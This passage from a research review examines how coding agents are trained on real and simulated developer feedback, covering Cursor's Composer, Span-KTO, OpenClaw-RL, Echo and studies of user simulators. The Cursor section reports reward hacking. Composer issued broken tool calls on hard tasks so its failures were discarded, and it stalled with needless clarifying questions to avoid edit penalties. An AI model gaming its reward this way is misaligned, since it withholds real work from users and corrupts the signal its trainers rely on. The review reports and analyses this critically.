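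### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains on what its users do next, so nobody has to vote. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. The current version of Composer, Cursor's coding model, serves live users while the editor records their reactions.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through the company's evaluations, which are meant to catch anything that got worse.
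5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and collects reactions to it.

Because the cycle is short, almost all the feedback is about the current policy's own attempts, which isn't possible with old logs. Even so, Jackson and colleagues call the training objective noisy and say they need large batches to see any progress.

Cursor tested an improved version of Composer 1.5 against the existing one on live users. With the improved version, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not publish sample sizes or margins of error, or say whether the percentages are relative. If they are, a 20% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to about 19.4%. An improvement of that size is worth having if it can be repeated many times, but the published figures don't show how many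 updates produced it.

The fall in latency also makes the result harder to interpret. In Copilot Arena, users became less likely to accept either completion as the wait grew longer. Some of Composer's users may have been happier because it answered sooner, which is a real benefit but little evidence about the quality of the code.

Composer also found two ways to raise its reward without serving users better. One involved tool calls, which the model issues to read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The discarded examples couldn't reinforce this behaviour directly. It probably became more common because training penalised real attempts at hard tasks but never penalised broken calls, so some of the probability that the real attempts lost shifted to broken calls.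 Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The other trick Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a turn with no edit carried no risk of a penalty. The reward never discouraged further questions, and the rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor had not changed the reward function. Jackson and colleagues do want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and SWE-chat's figures suggest that agents ask too rarely.

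Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people who are trying to get work done won't put up with it. This seems partly right, since a developer who receives a needless question is still waiting for the fix, while cheating on a simulated task just earns the model a higher score. But monitoring of the editing rate caught the excess questions. Both faults were in the rules that turned users' behaviour into a number, and training with simulated users requires such rules too.

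### Learning from logged complaints

Recorded feedback can be useful for training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trained a model on logs of senior software engineers at their own company using a coding assistant in their daily work. The logs contain 125,528 sessions and 535,737 rounds, where a round is one user message and the assistant's full response to it.

Engineers rarely give scores, so a language model read each session and inferred them. For each round, it labelled the user's reaction to the preceding response as positive, neutral or negative. It had to cite the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. It separately recorded whether the user was fair, since people sometimes reject work that followed their instructions exactly.

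Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Satisfied engineers mostly ask for the next thing. Of the negative reactions, 56.6% were about errors in execution and 21.1% were about misunderstandings of the request.

The negative share is less than half of SWE-chat's pushback rate. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between the two groups of users, but the two teams also gave their labelling models opposing instructions. The Qwen team told its model that a missed signal was better than a wrong label, while Baumann and colleagues told theirs to lean towards pushback if a message contained words like "wrong" or "undo". A realistic complaint rate for a simulated developer therefore depends on what counts as a complaint.

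The simplest way to train on these logs, which the team used as its baseline, is to imitate every response, whatever the user thought of it. This averaged 41.8% on three versions of SWE-bench. Another method gives more weight to responses that users liked and less to those they disliked, but its results were sensitive to the weights chosen. Reducing the weight of disliked responses to 0.8 raised the average to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and ignoring those responses altogether gave 37.2%.

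The Qwen team concludes that disliked responses still contain much worth learning. This is plausible, since the agent that committed too early in the Save-button session had still found the right file. But that conclusion doesn't explain why halving their weight did more harm than removing the responses, so some of the variation may be noise.

Changing weights can only make the model imitate a response more or less. To push it away from disliked responses, the team adapted a method called KTO to work on parts of a session, and called the result Span-KTO. A span $S$ is a stretch of the agent's output that drew one kind of reaction. For each span, the method calculates how much more likely the output has become since training began:

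$$r_\theta(x,S)=\sum_{t \in S}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x$ is the context, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss for the span is then

$$\ell(S)=\begin{cases}-\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta-z)\big) & \text{if the user liked it}\\ -\lambda_l\,\sigma\big(-\beta(r_\theta-z)\big) & \text{if the user disliked it}\end{cases}$$

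where $z$ is a running average of $r_\theta$ over recent spans, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and $\beta$, $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ are settings that control the strength of the push. Training lowers the loss by making liked spans more likely than average and disliked spans less likely. Because $\sigma$ flattens out, a span that has already moved a long way gets little further push. On neutral spans, the model goes on imitating as before.

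Span-KTO beat plain imitation on all five benchmarks in the paper. The success rate rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and by 7.8 points on the multilingual version. The largest gain was on the company's private Aone-bench, from 14.8% to 28.1%. On OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions of its working environment, Span-KTO scored 67.4%, compared with 62.3% for plain imitation and 67.0% for simple reweighting. The paper's introduction calls all five benchmarks internal, although three are the public SWE-bench sets.

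Both models learned from the same engineers' sessions, but only Span-KTO used the engineers' reactions. These gains are therefore fairly good evidence that reactions contain useful information beyond the code itself. The experiment doesn't compare real reactions with simulated ones. The team reports the best checkpoint for each method, which may inflate all the scores, and it measured success on benchmarks without asking engineers whether they preferred the new model.

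The closest available evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, where a model graded the agents' conduct. Conduct scores rose by at most 7% on tasks the agent solved, but on tasks it failed, the efficiency score rose by 34.5% and the communication score by 26.5%. Training on the complaints in the logs might be expected to produce an agent that stops retrying a hopeless approach and explains the problem clearly, though the grader was again a model.

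### Corrections in words and in code

Labelling a user's message "negative" discards most of its content. If the developer with the Save button objects, "I wanted to try it before you committed", the message contains both a verdict and an instruction. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains on both.

The system treats whatever follows an action as feedback on it, such as a user's reply, an error message or a test result. A judge model uses this feedback to rate the action as good, bad or neither several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the feedback also shows what should have been different, the judge condenses it into a short hint, such as "let the user try a change before committing it".

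The system then adds the hint to the prompt, as if it had been there from the start. The same model, given the hint, serves as the teacher. At each position in the original response, the system compares the probabilities that the teacher and the model without the hint give to likely tokens, and training moves the model towards the teacher. The commands that committed the change should become less likely, while the edit that repaired the button should be largely unaffected. An ordinary GRPO reward would have applied equally to every token in the response.

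A poor hint can make the teacher's predictions very different from the model's, which makes training unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore generate several hints and choose the one for which the teacher's likely tokens best match the model's. They also cap the adjustment at each token.

The paper presents this as learning from use, but language models played the users in the personal-assistant experiments. A simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher gave the agent school mathematics tasks, and each had a simple preference that the agent had to discover, such as avoiding bold text or using warm phrases. When all three trained one shared model, the combined method needed 10.3 sessions on average to satisfy them, against 14.1 with the votes alone and 29.7 with the hints alone. With a separate model for each user, it needed 15.0 sessions, and two systems that only store notes about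 the user needed 15.1. For the software tasks, the feedback came from tests and tools. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* reports that success on the software tasks rose from about 5% to 18% over 35 training steps. The method for extracting instructions from replies looks promising, but these experiments didn't test it on replies from real developers.

Developers can also correct an agent by rewriting its code. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a completion model at Tencent on the code that developers ended up with. When a developer requests a completion, the system saves the text before and after the cursor. Once the developer has moved on, it takes the text now between those two pieces as the correct answer. Another language model trims this to the length of a sensible suggestion. The completion model then learns to produce the result from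 the original context through supervised fine-tuning.

Over five months of refining this process, the share of suggestions that Tencent's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Acceptance can rise simply because a model makes fewer low-confidence suggestions, and *Echo* trains its model to suggest nothing in some situations. But the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so withholding suggestions can't fully explain the increase. Acceptance also rose among users outside the company, from 25.01% with the earlier model to 37.55% with the new one. This is the best evidence here that feedback from one group of developers can help another.

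But completions are much simpler than an agent's work. Dong and colleagues point out that an agent's task may take days, after which it is hard to tell which of its proposals led to the final code. The final code also doesn't record complaints about how the agent worked. The Save-button developer who objected to an early commit might have kept every line of the edit, so a system trained only on the final file would learn nothing from the objection.

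### When developers say nothing

Real developers usually give no explicit feedback, so training systems need a rule for interpreting silence. In Copilot Arena, users cast fewer than three votes per thousand suggestions served. Span-KTO trains the model to imitate the neutral rounds in the Qwen logs, which in effect treats them as acceptable. Cursor and Tencent infer approval when code stays in place.

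Code can survive because nobody examined it. In SWE-chat, the sessions with the highest survival rate, where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, were also the least secure. Baumann and colleagues scanned each commit for known vulnerability patterns and found 0.47 new problems per thousand added lines in those sessions, against 0.12 where people wrote all the code. One rule about build settings accounts for a third of all the findings, so the nearly fourfold difference shouldn't be taken as a measure of overall danger. Still, a reward based on survival would have favoured the code with the most flaws. Dong and colleagues also worry that the code a developer settles on may be a quick hack.

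A simulated reviewer can be made to inspect everything and give an opinion each time, which would make its feedback more informative than most developers' feedback but less realistic.

Delay makes a user's silence harder to interpret. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of an edit. They expect users to react less often, but to a complete result, as agents start to work for hours in the background. A five-hour training cycle won't help much if the developer doesn't look at the work until the next morning.

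Privacy protections limit what researchers can learn from the reactions they do receive. Copilot Arena lets users withhold their code, and when they do, researchers know which completion the user chose but not what either one contained. SWE-chat removes names, contact details and passwords, and it does not collect images. For the developer in the opening section who answered a false claim of success with a screenshot, the dataset would include the complaint but not the screenshot that explained it. A simulator trained on such data could more easily learn when people complain than what they saw before complaining.

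Companies hold far richer records, but outsiders can't check what they do with them. Cursor, Alibaba's Qwen team and Tencent each trained on private records and reported their own gains, although the Qwen team's results include scores on three public benchmarks. Cursor was also open about its failures, which is some reason to trust its account. But none of them trained the same agent once on real reactions and once on simulated ones, so their results don't show how much a company would lose by using a simulator.

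## Do simulated users react as real users do?

Researchers can check a simulated developer against a real one by stopping a recorded session just before the developer's reply, letting the simulator write its own, and comparing the two. They can also have people and simulators talk to the same agent and fill in the same survey afterwards. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how well an agent does with simulated people and with real ones. The studies of coding are small, so the most detailed measurements come from customer service.

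### Replying at the same moment

*SWE-WhatIf* applies the first method to 89 recorded coding sessions, in each of which the user pushed back at least once. Five simulators had to reply at the 569 points where the real user had replied. All five ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so they differed only in their design:

- a goal list, which has the user's intents and criteria and a plain instruction to reply as the user;
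- a terse colleague, which has the same list and the persona from *SWE-INTERACT*, but can't search the workspace as the original can;
- a conditional script, the design of Wu and colleagues, which has the real user's later messages in its prompt;
- the paper's own intent model, with and without a profile of the user's writing style.

Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, compared each reply with the real one and rated its content and style from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the two ratings and rescaled the result to a range of 0 to 100. In a harder version of the test, the simulator wrote three replies in a row, so its own earlier messages replaced the real user's. The researchers then repeated both versions on sessions that a model had paraphrased, with some neighbouring user messages merged, to see whether the simulators depended on the exact wording.

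| Simulator | One reply | Three replies | Rewritten sessions | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal list | 26.3 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 55.1 |
| Terse colleague | 35.0 | 31.4 | 33.1 | 50.6 |
| Conditional script | 51.3 | 40.4 | 44.7 | 55.6 |
| Intent model without style profile | 51.8 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.9 |
| Intent model with style profile | 53.2 | 44.9 | 45.1 | 66.3 |

The best score for a single reply, 53.2, corresponds to an average rating of about 3.1 out of 5. It's hard to say how good that is, because nobody measured how closely a second person, or the same developer on another day, would have matched the recorded reply. The conditional script scored only 51.3 even though it was given the real user's words, so knowing what the user eventually said evidently isn't enough to determine what to say at a given point in the conversation.

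The weakest and strongest simulators differ more in style than in content. For single replies, the goal list scored 36.6 on content and 16.1 on style, while the full intent model scored 49.5 and 57.0. Removing the style profile from the full model lowered its style score to 54.2 but left its content score at 49.5, so a simulator can sound more like a particular developer without better matching what that developer wanted.

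Single replies can also be misleading, because a simulator whose replies fit a recorded conversation may behave strangely when it has to carry on a whole session itself. In a separate test, GPT-6 Luna saw a real and a simulated version of an interaction and had to pick the real one. With single replies from the conditional script, its accuracy was 26.3 points from the 50% expected by guessing. With whole sessions, the gap was 47.8 points, so it could tell real from simulated almost every time. For the intent model, the gap was 19.7 points with single replies and 24.7 with whole sessions.

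### Reacting to a different agent

The last column of the table covers the situation that matters most for training, in which the agent does something the recorded agent never did. No recording shows how the user would have reacted, so the researchers listed the actions that each user had objected to. They then ran two versions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5, one told to repeat those actions and one told to avoid them. A simulator that captures the user's preferences should be easier for the second agent to satisfy than for the first.

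To compare the two, they adjusted each agent's success for the effort it cost the user:

$$\text{adjusted success} = s \cdot \frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1}$$

Here $s$ is the percentage of the user's goals that the agent met, as judged by a language model, and $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. The score depends heavily on how many messages the simulated user sends. If the real developer sent four and the simulated one sends only one because the agent made no mistake, $s$ is multiplied by 2.5.

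With the full intent model, the agent that avoided the complaints won 66.3% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. It did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23. This result was statistically significant, as was the result for the version without the style profile. The other three simulators did not reliably favour the agent that avoided the complaints, and the result for the terse colleague was almost exactly even.

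So if one of those three had provided the conversations for training, an agent might have gained little by dropping habits that real users disliked. But the test covers only the removal of a known mistake. An agent in training will also make new mistakes, and the test can't show whether the simulator would object to them as the developer would.

The researchers also examined the simulators' errors. One researcher labelled turns from 100 replays, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the rest. The model's labels agreed fairly well with the researcher's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the share of replays in which each error occurred at least once.

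| Simulator | Asks too early | Asks for extra work | Lets the agent carry on | Leaves out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal list | 78% | 64% | 2% | 19% |
| Terse colleague | 53% | 70% | 3% | 24% |
| Conditional script | 13% | 45% | 96% | 35% |
| Intent model with style profile | 33% | 52% | 6% | 21% |

With every design, simulated users made extra requests in at least 45% of replays. These are requests that the real user never made, such as asking the agent to paste a list of changes or run the checks again. By this measure, simulated developers supervise more closely than real ones. The conditional script also had the opposite fault, the passivity described earlier, in 96% of its replays.

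The intent model reduces the worst of these errors but doesn't eliminate any of them. A replay counts as faulty after a single bad turn, so the simulator's error rate per message is lower than these figures. During training, though, one unrealistic turn can change everything that follows it.

*SWE-WhatIf* compares its simulator's results with one source outside the recordings, Agent Arena, which ranks models from real users' coding sessions. The researchers ranked five coding models by their adjusted success with the simulator on 58 tasks, and this ranking agreed with Agent Arena's on nine of the ten pairs of models. The leaderboard from the conditional script's developers agreed with Agent Arena's on eight.

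### Users judge their simulated selves

People can also say whether a simulator resembles them. For *SWE-WhatIf*, 16 people who use coding agents each contributed one of their sessions. The researchers built a simulator of each person from that session and had the simulator work with three agents for up to three turns each. The participants then read the replays without knowing which agent was which.

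Participants judged that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Thirteen of the 16 agreed that their simulated self worded messages as they do, and the same number agreed that it asked for things and reacted as they do. Five found it more formal or wordier than they are. Three complained that it kept insisting on something they would have let go. In one case, the simulated user kept asking for a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network or shell access.

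Only four of the 16 participants were software engineers, and six had non-technical jobs. This matters less now that many people who aren't programmers build software with agents, but the study provides little evidence about experienced developers maintaining a large codebase. Participants judged whether the simulated messages sounded plausible, which is an easier test to pass than predicting what they would have sent. For 10 participants, the replays started at a point where they had not objected to anything, so the results are a weak test of how well the simulator reproduces complaints.

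After reading the replays, 14 participants ranked the agents differently than they had predicted. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. Participants evidently learned something from seeing three agents attempt their own task, but they could have learned it from a simulator that was only partly faithful.

### Knowing when to object, and to what

Another test looks at corrections. *TellOnce* describes a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules for a coding agent, so the user doesn't have to repeat them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the system with simulated users and checked the simulation procedure against the interaction histories of five AI researchers. The histories provided 357 moments when a researcher corrected the agent and 433 comparable moments when none did.

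The simulator was good at timing its corrections. It issued a correction at 95.3% of the moments when the real person did (recall) and stayed silent at 94.0% of the moments when the person was silent (specificity). Of the corrections it issued, 86.4% matched a real one (precision). These figures are averages over the five researchers.

The simulator was much worse at identifying the complaint. When real users corrected the agent, the simulator's feedback recovered the preference behind the correction only 66.8% of the time. If the developer with the Save button objects that the agent committed too early, such a simulator will usually object too, but it might complain about missing tests instead. An agent trained on that reply would learn that it had done something wrong, but it would change the wrong habit. This is especially harmful for methods such as *OpenClaw-RL*, which extract an instruction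 from the words of the complaint.

The simulator's precision also depends on how often real users make corrections. Corrections make up 45% of the moments in this test because the researchers assembled the sample that way. If real users corrected an agent at one moment in ten, and the simulator's recall and specificity stayed the same, more than a third of its corrections would come when a real user would have said nothing. The real rate is uncertain because SWE-chat and the Qwen team's logs differ by a factor of two in how often users complain.

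*TellOnce* and *SWE-WhatIf* set different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on how good simulators are. *TellOnce* mainly asks for a yes or a no, and simulators score much lower when the content of the complaint counts. *SWE-WhatIf* compares whole messages. Both suggest that simulators reproduce general user behavior better than a particular user's preferences. Five AI researchers are also a narrow group, and they may correct agents more consistently than most people do.

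### People and models as customers

The coding studies have no human benchmark for their simulators, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides one for customer service. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The people and models received the same written goals, and the agent was always GPT-5.2.

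To summarise how closely a model resembled the people, Zhou and colleagues devised the User-Sim Index. It averages six scores that run from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour:

- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages;
- information pattern, or how much the user reveals at once and how early;
- clarification, which covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty;
- reaction to errors, which covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

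Each of these combines several measurements. For a measurement with the value $M$ among simulated users and $H$ among people, the score is

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \cdot \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

The score is 100 when the values for simulated and real users are equal, and it falls as the gap between them grows. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

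The fifth score compares outcomes. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bins by difficulty and calculate the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

where $|S_b|$ of the $N$ tasks fall in bin $b$, and $\hat p$ is the agent's success rate there with simulated or human users. This is the average gap in success, weighted by the number of tasks, and the index uses $100(1-\text{ECE})$. The sixth score measures how close the simulator's survey ratings come to people's.

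The best simulator Zhou and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, against 92.7 when they compared groups of people with one another in the same way. The gap was largest in communication style, where the best model scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4. Some models came much closer on other parts. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 87.6 on reactions to errors, against 93.5 for people.

An overall score can hide large differences between measures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 overall but only 26.4 on communication style, even though its outcome error was 0.081, the same as between groups of people. A simulator can therefore predict an agent's success rate without talking like a customer. That wouldn't be enough for training, because the agent learns from the conversations as well as the results.

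More capable models weren't reliably better at this. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older GPT-4o scored 71.2. Four models that their developers had trained specifically to imitate users or characters scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.1, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind the coding simulators, does better.

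### What the customers did differently

In the transcripts of one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed a name and postcode without writing a full sentence, didn't know which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full, friendly sentences and finished in three turns.

In another task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised for its own confusion and told the agent to add three bags to the booking, which the agent had just described as a different trip. In a coding session, this would be like a developer learning that the agent had opened the wrong file and telling it to edit that file anyway.

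The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models as customers than with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and as high as 77.8% with a simulator. Phan and colleagues report the same success rate with people in the experiment described earlier, so the two results may not be independent.

Some of the behavioural measurements are crude, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The study uses lists of words and text patterns to identify politeness, doubt and frustration, and its score for error reactions counts every angry or accusatory turn, even if the agent had not just made an error. The study also kept only the human conversations that GPT-5 judged to show faithful role-playing and thoughtful survey answers. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. If it tended to reject careless or erratic customers, the remaining people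 would look more orderly than real customers usually are, and the true gap between simulated and real users would be wider than the study measured.

Prompting a simulated developer to be more difficult doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language became rarer despite the instruction. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in outcomes rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt for one model, and a better prompt may exist.

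### Satisfaction and success

After each conversation, people rated the agent on qualities such as efficiency and smoothness, and on whether they would use it again. When GPT-5.1 answered the same survey about the same conversations, it gave higher ratings on nearly every question about the experience. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale, and willingness to reuse the agent 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did. Zhou and colleagues examined this model closely because its agreement with people was about average.

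Rating like a person also seems to be a separate ability from talking like one. Claude 3 Haiku had the best score for ratings, 78.3, and the worst for communication style, 22.1. A team that uses one model for both jobs would have to check its performance on each.

τ-bench itself ignores satisfaction. It gives a reward of 1 if the database ends in the expected state and 0 otherwise. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and judged 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The statistical association between the reward and their judgement was weak (a Cramér's V of 0.168, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect association).

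Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rule-based reward misses what users care about, but part of the disagreement between the reward and users' ratings probably has another cause. Customers see the agent's message that a refund is on its way but can't check the database, so some of the satisfied ones may have been misinformed. Later audits also found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench. The same ambiguity arises in coding, where a developer may believe a button works until they reload the page. A user's satisfaction at the end of a session and a check of the result measure different things, and neither is a reliable guide to the other.

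### Which simulator, and which people?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) show that an agent's success rate can depend on which model simulates the user. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking in between. The newer models may have seen the benchmark in their training data, which could explain some of the difference.

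Simulated users' errors vary with the difficulty of the task. This matters under GRPO, which ignores a constant added to every reward, so a uniform shift of 9 points would do little damage. Seshadri and colleagues had people in four countries attempt 18 of the tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States and 50% of the time with simulated users. This overall difference is modest, but at individual levels the two rates differed by 15.1 points on average. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

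The first of those findings is partly a result of the study's design. Seshadri and colleagues defined the hardest level as tasks with no success in five simulated runs. Some tasks will fail all five by chance and do better when run again with any user, real or simulated. Chance explains the second finding less well, because real users' success rate was well below even the average simulated rate.

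The simulation also matched some groups of people better than others. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time among White participants who speak Standard American English, with a calibration error of 11.7 points, and 39.4% of the time among Black participants who speak African American Vernacular English, with an error of 20.3 points. The difference in success remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. The gap was wider among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but only 22 of the Black participants were in that age group. Among participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2% and errors from 15.6 to 18.9 points. The differences in success between countries were not significant.

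No comparable breakdown exists for the coding simulators. Of the 89 sessions in *SWE-WhatIf*, 82 were in English, and all came from people who chose to publish their work. Simulators may poorly represent developers who write hurried or non-standard English.

All of these customers were also role-playing. They had no real luggage to return and lost nothing if the agent failed, whereas a developer has to maintain the code the agent writes. Even so, they were blunter than the models. A developer with a deadline might be blunter still, or might stop replying and fix the file by hand, which a simulator that can only send messages cannot do. The customer-service results are good evidence that language models have certain habits when they play users, but those habits could be much stronger or weaker in coding. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding.

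### What a coding agent could learn from these habits

These studies repeatedly find that simulated users tend to be more cooperative and more satisfied than real users, to give more complete information, and to vary less from one another. None of the studies trained a coding agent to test the effects of these differences, so the consequences below are inferences from how reinforcement learning works.

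A simulated user who is too cooperative helps the agent past its mistakes. In the customer-service study, models used less accusatory language than people did, and some changed their approach about twice as often. The conditional script for coding let the agent continue where the real user had intervened. With such a user, an attempt that edits the wrong file can end as well as one that first checks which file matters, so the agent would have little reason to check. It would also get little practice at recovering from a message such as "still broken" that doesn't explain what is wrong.

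If simulated developers nearly always state everything they want, an agent doesn't need to ask questions, and it can also learn that whatever they haven't mentioned is unwanted. Real developers often leave out what seems obvious to them. The developer in the Save button example might never say that a failed save should show an error message, and an agent trained on complete requests could therefore leave it out. The coding evidence agrees with the customer-service evidence on this, at least for the simulator given a goal list, which asked for things too early in 78% of replays.

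Training with simulated users who all write alike would give the agent a narrow idea of how people write. It could come to rely on the polite, full sentences that models usually use to express approval or add a requirement. A developer might just write "ok", which could mean that the plan is good or only that they have read it. An agent that has rarely seen such a message could take it as approval and commit the change. Training with several simulating models might widen the range somewhat, though all the models in the customer-service study wrote very differently from people.

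A simulated user that is too easily pleased does harm when it gives nearly every attempt close to the top mark for a quality such as how natural the agent seems. The ratings then can't be used to tell a clear explanation from a tiresome one, so the agent improves mainly on other qualities where the ratings still differ.

Simulated users in coding tasks also deviate from real users by asking for extra work, a deviation the customer-service studies don't emphasise. An agent trained on frequent requests to "show me the diff" or "run the tests again" may learn to do both without being asked. Rerunning the tests is usually a good habit, but pasting every change into the conversation is less welcome because the developer has to scroll past it.

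## What do coding agents learn from simulated users?

Researchers have already trained agents with simulated users, including some agents that write code. This training can teach an agent to write better code or to interact with the user, for instance by asking about a detail the developer left out. Testing the agent on complete requests helps distinguish the two. If it does better after training even when the opening message contains everything it needs, it has become a better programmer, but if it does better only when the message is vague, it has mostly learned to get information from the user.

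The fullest experiment with real repositories is PPP (productivity, proactivity and personalisation), which Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They trained agents for software and web research, but the results below are for software only.

### How UserVille works

PPP trains its agent in UserVille, an environment that turns existing tasks into conversations. A language model makes each task description vague, which cuts GitHub issues from 194 words to 11 on average. The agent starts with the vague version and can ask questions of a simulated user, played by GPT-5-Nano, which answers from the full description.

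Most simulated users also have a preference about how the agent should ask questions. Of the 20 user types, 12 appear in training and 8 only in testing. Some users want short questions, others want multiple-choice questions, and others want no questions. The preferences kept for testing are stranger, such as questions in Italian, in capital letters, without commas, or with a joke. They test whether the agent has learned to follow preferences in general or just the ones it saw in training.

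All of these preferences concern the questions the agent asks, not the code or how the agent works on it. The developer in the Save-button session, for example, wanted to try a change before the agent committed it, but UserVille has no preference that would teach an agent to wait.

The simulator also sorts each question by the effort it would take to answer:

- Low: the full description contains the answer. "What happens when you click Save?" would usually qualify.
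- Medium: the description doesn't contain the answer, and the user thinks about it before giving up and saying "I don't know".
- High: the user would have to do extra work, such as reading the code to find out which function handles the click.

A session counts as high-effort if it contains even one high-effort question. It also counts as high-effort if the agent gets a vague task wrong without asking anything, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake.

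### What the reward encourages

The reward for an attempt is the sum of three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{Prod}} + R_{\text{Proact}} + R_{\text{Pers}}$$

$R_{\text{Prod}}$ is the task score. To save computing time, training only required the agent to list the functions that needed changing, not repair them. The score was F1, which is high only if the list includes most of the right functions and few wrong ones.

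$R_{\text{Proact}}$ adds 0.05 if every question is low-effort, and subtracts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. $R_{\text{Pers}}$ adds 0.05 if the agent fully follows the user's preference. Otherwise it subtracts a penalty that depends on the preference, such as 0.1 for an overlong question to a user who likes short ones, or 1 for any question to a user who wants none.

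Suppose the agent makes two attempts at the Save-button task. Attempt A scores 0.60 at finding the functions and asks one low-effort question in the form the user prefers. Attempt B scores 0.70 and also follows the preference, but asks one medium-effort question and one high-effort question. Their rewards are

$$R_A = 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.70$$

$$R_B = 0.70 - 0.10 - 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.15$$

If these two attempts form a GRPO group, the mean reward is 0.425 and the standard deviation is 0.275, so attempt A has an advantage of +1 and attempt B has −1. Training makes everything the agent did in attempt B less likely, including the steps that located the functions more accurately. In a group of two, any difference in reward gives advantages of +1 and −1. Sun and colleagues used groups of eight, where the size of the difference matters more.

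With these coefficients, a high-effort question lowers the reward by 0.55, including the lost bonus, so asking it raises the total reward only if the answer raises F1 by more than that. This is sensible for a question such as "which function handles the click?", since the agent can read the code itself, but less so for a decision that only the user can make. If the issue doesn't mention what should happen when a save fails, asking about it counts as medium-effort at best, though a real developer might be glad the agent asked. UserVille mainly rewards an agent for recovering a description that already exists. Real developers often work out what they want during the session, and this reward gives the agent little reason to help them do so.

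### Better questions, similar localisation

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, for 200 steps, then tested it on 488 SWE-bench Verified tasks with vague requests. In the table, the proactivity score is the percentage of sessions that were low-effort, and the personalisation score is the percentage that followed the user's preference, among sessions with at least one question.

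| Agent | Localisation (F1) | Proactivity | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.83 | 36.60 | 12.96 |
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| Trained with the full reward | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |
| Trained without the proactivity reward | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 |
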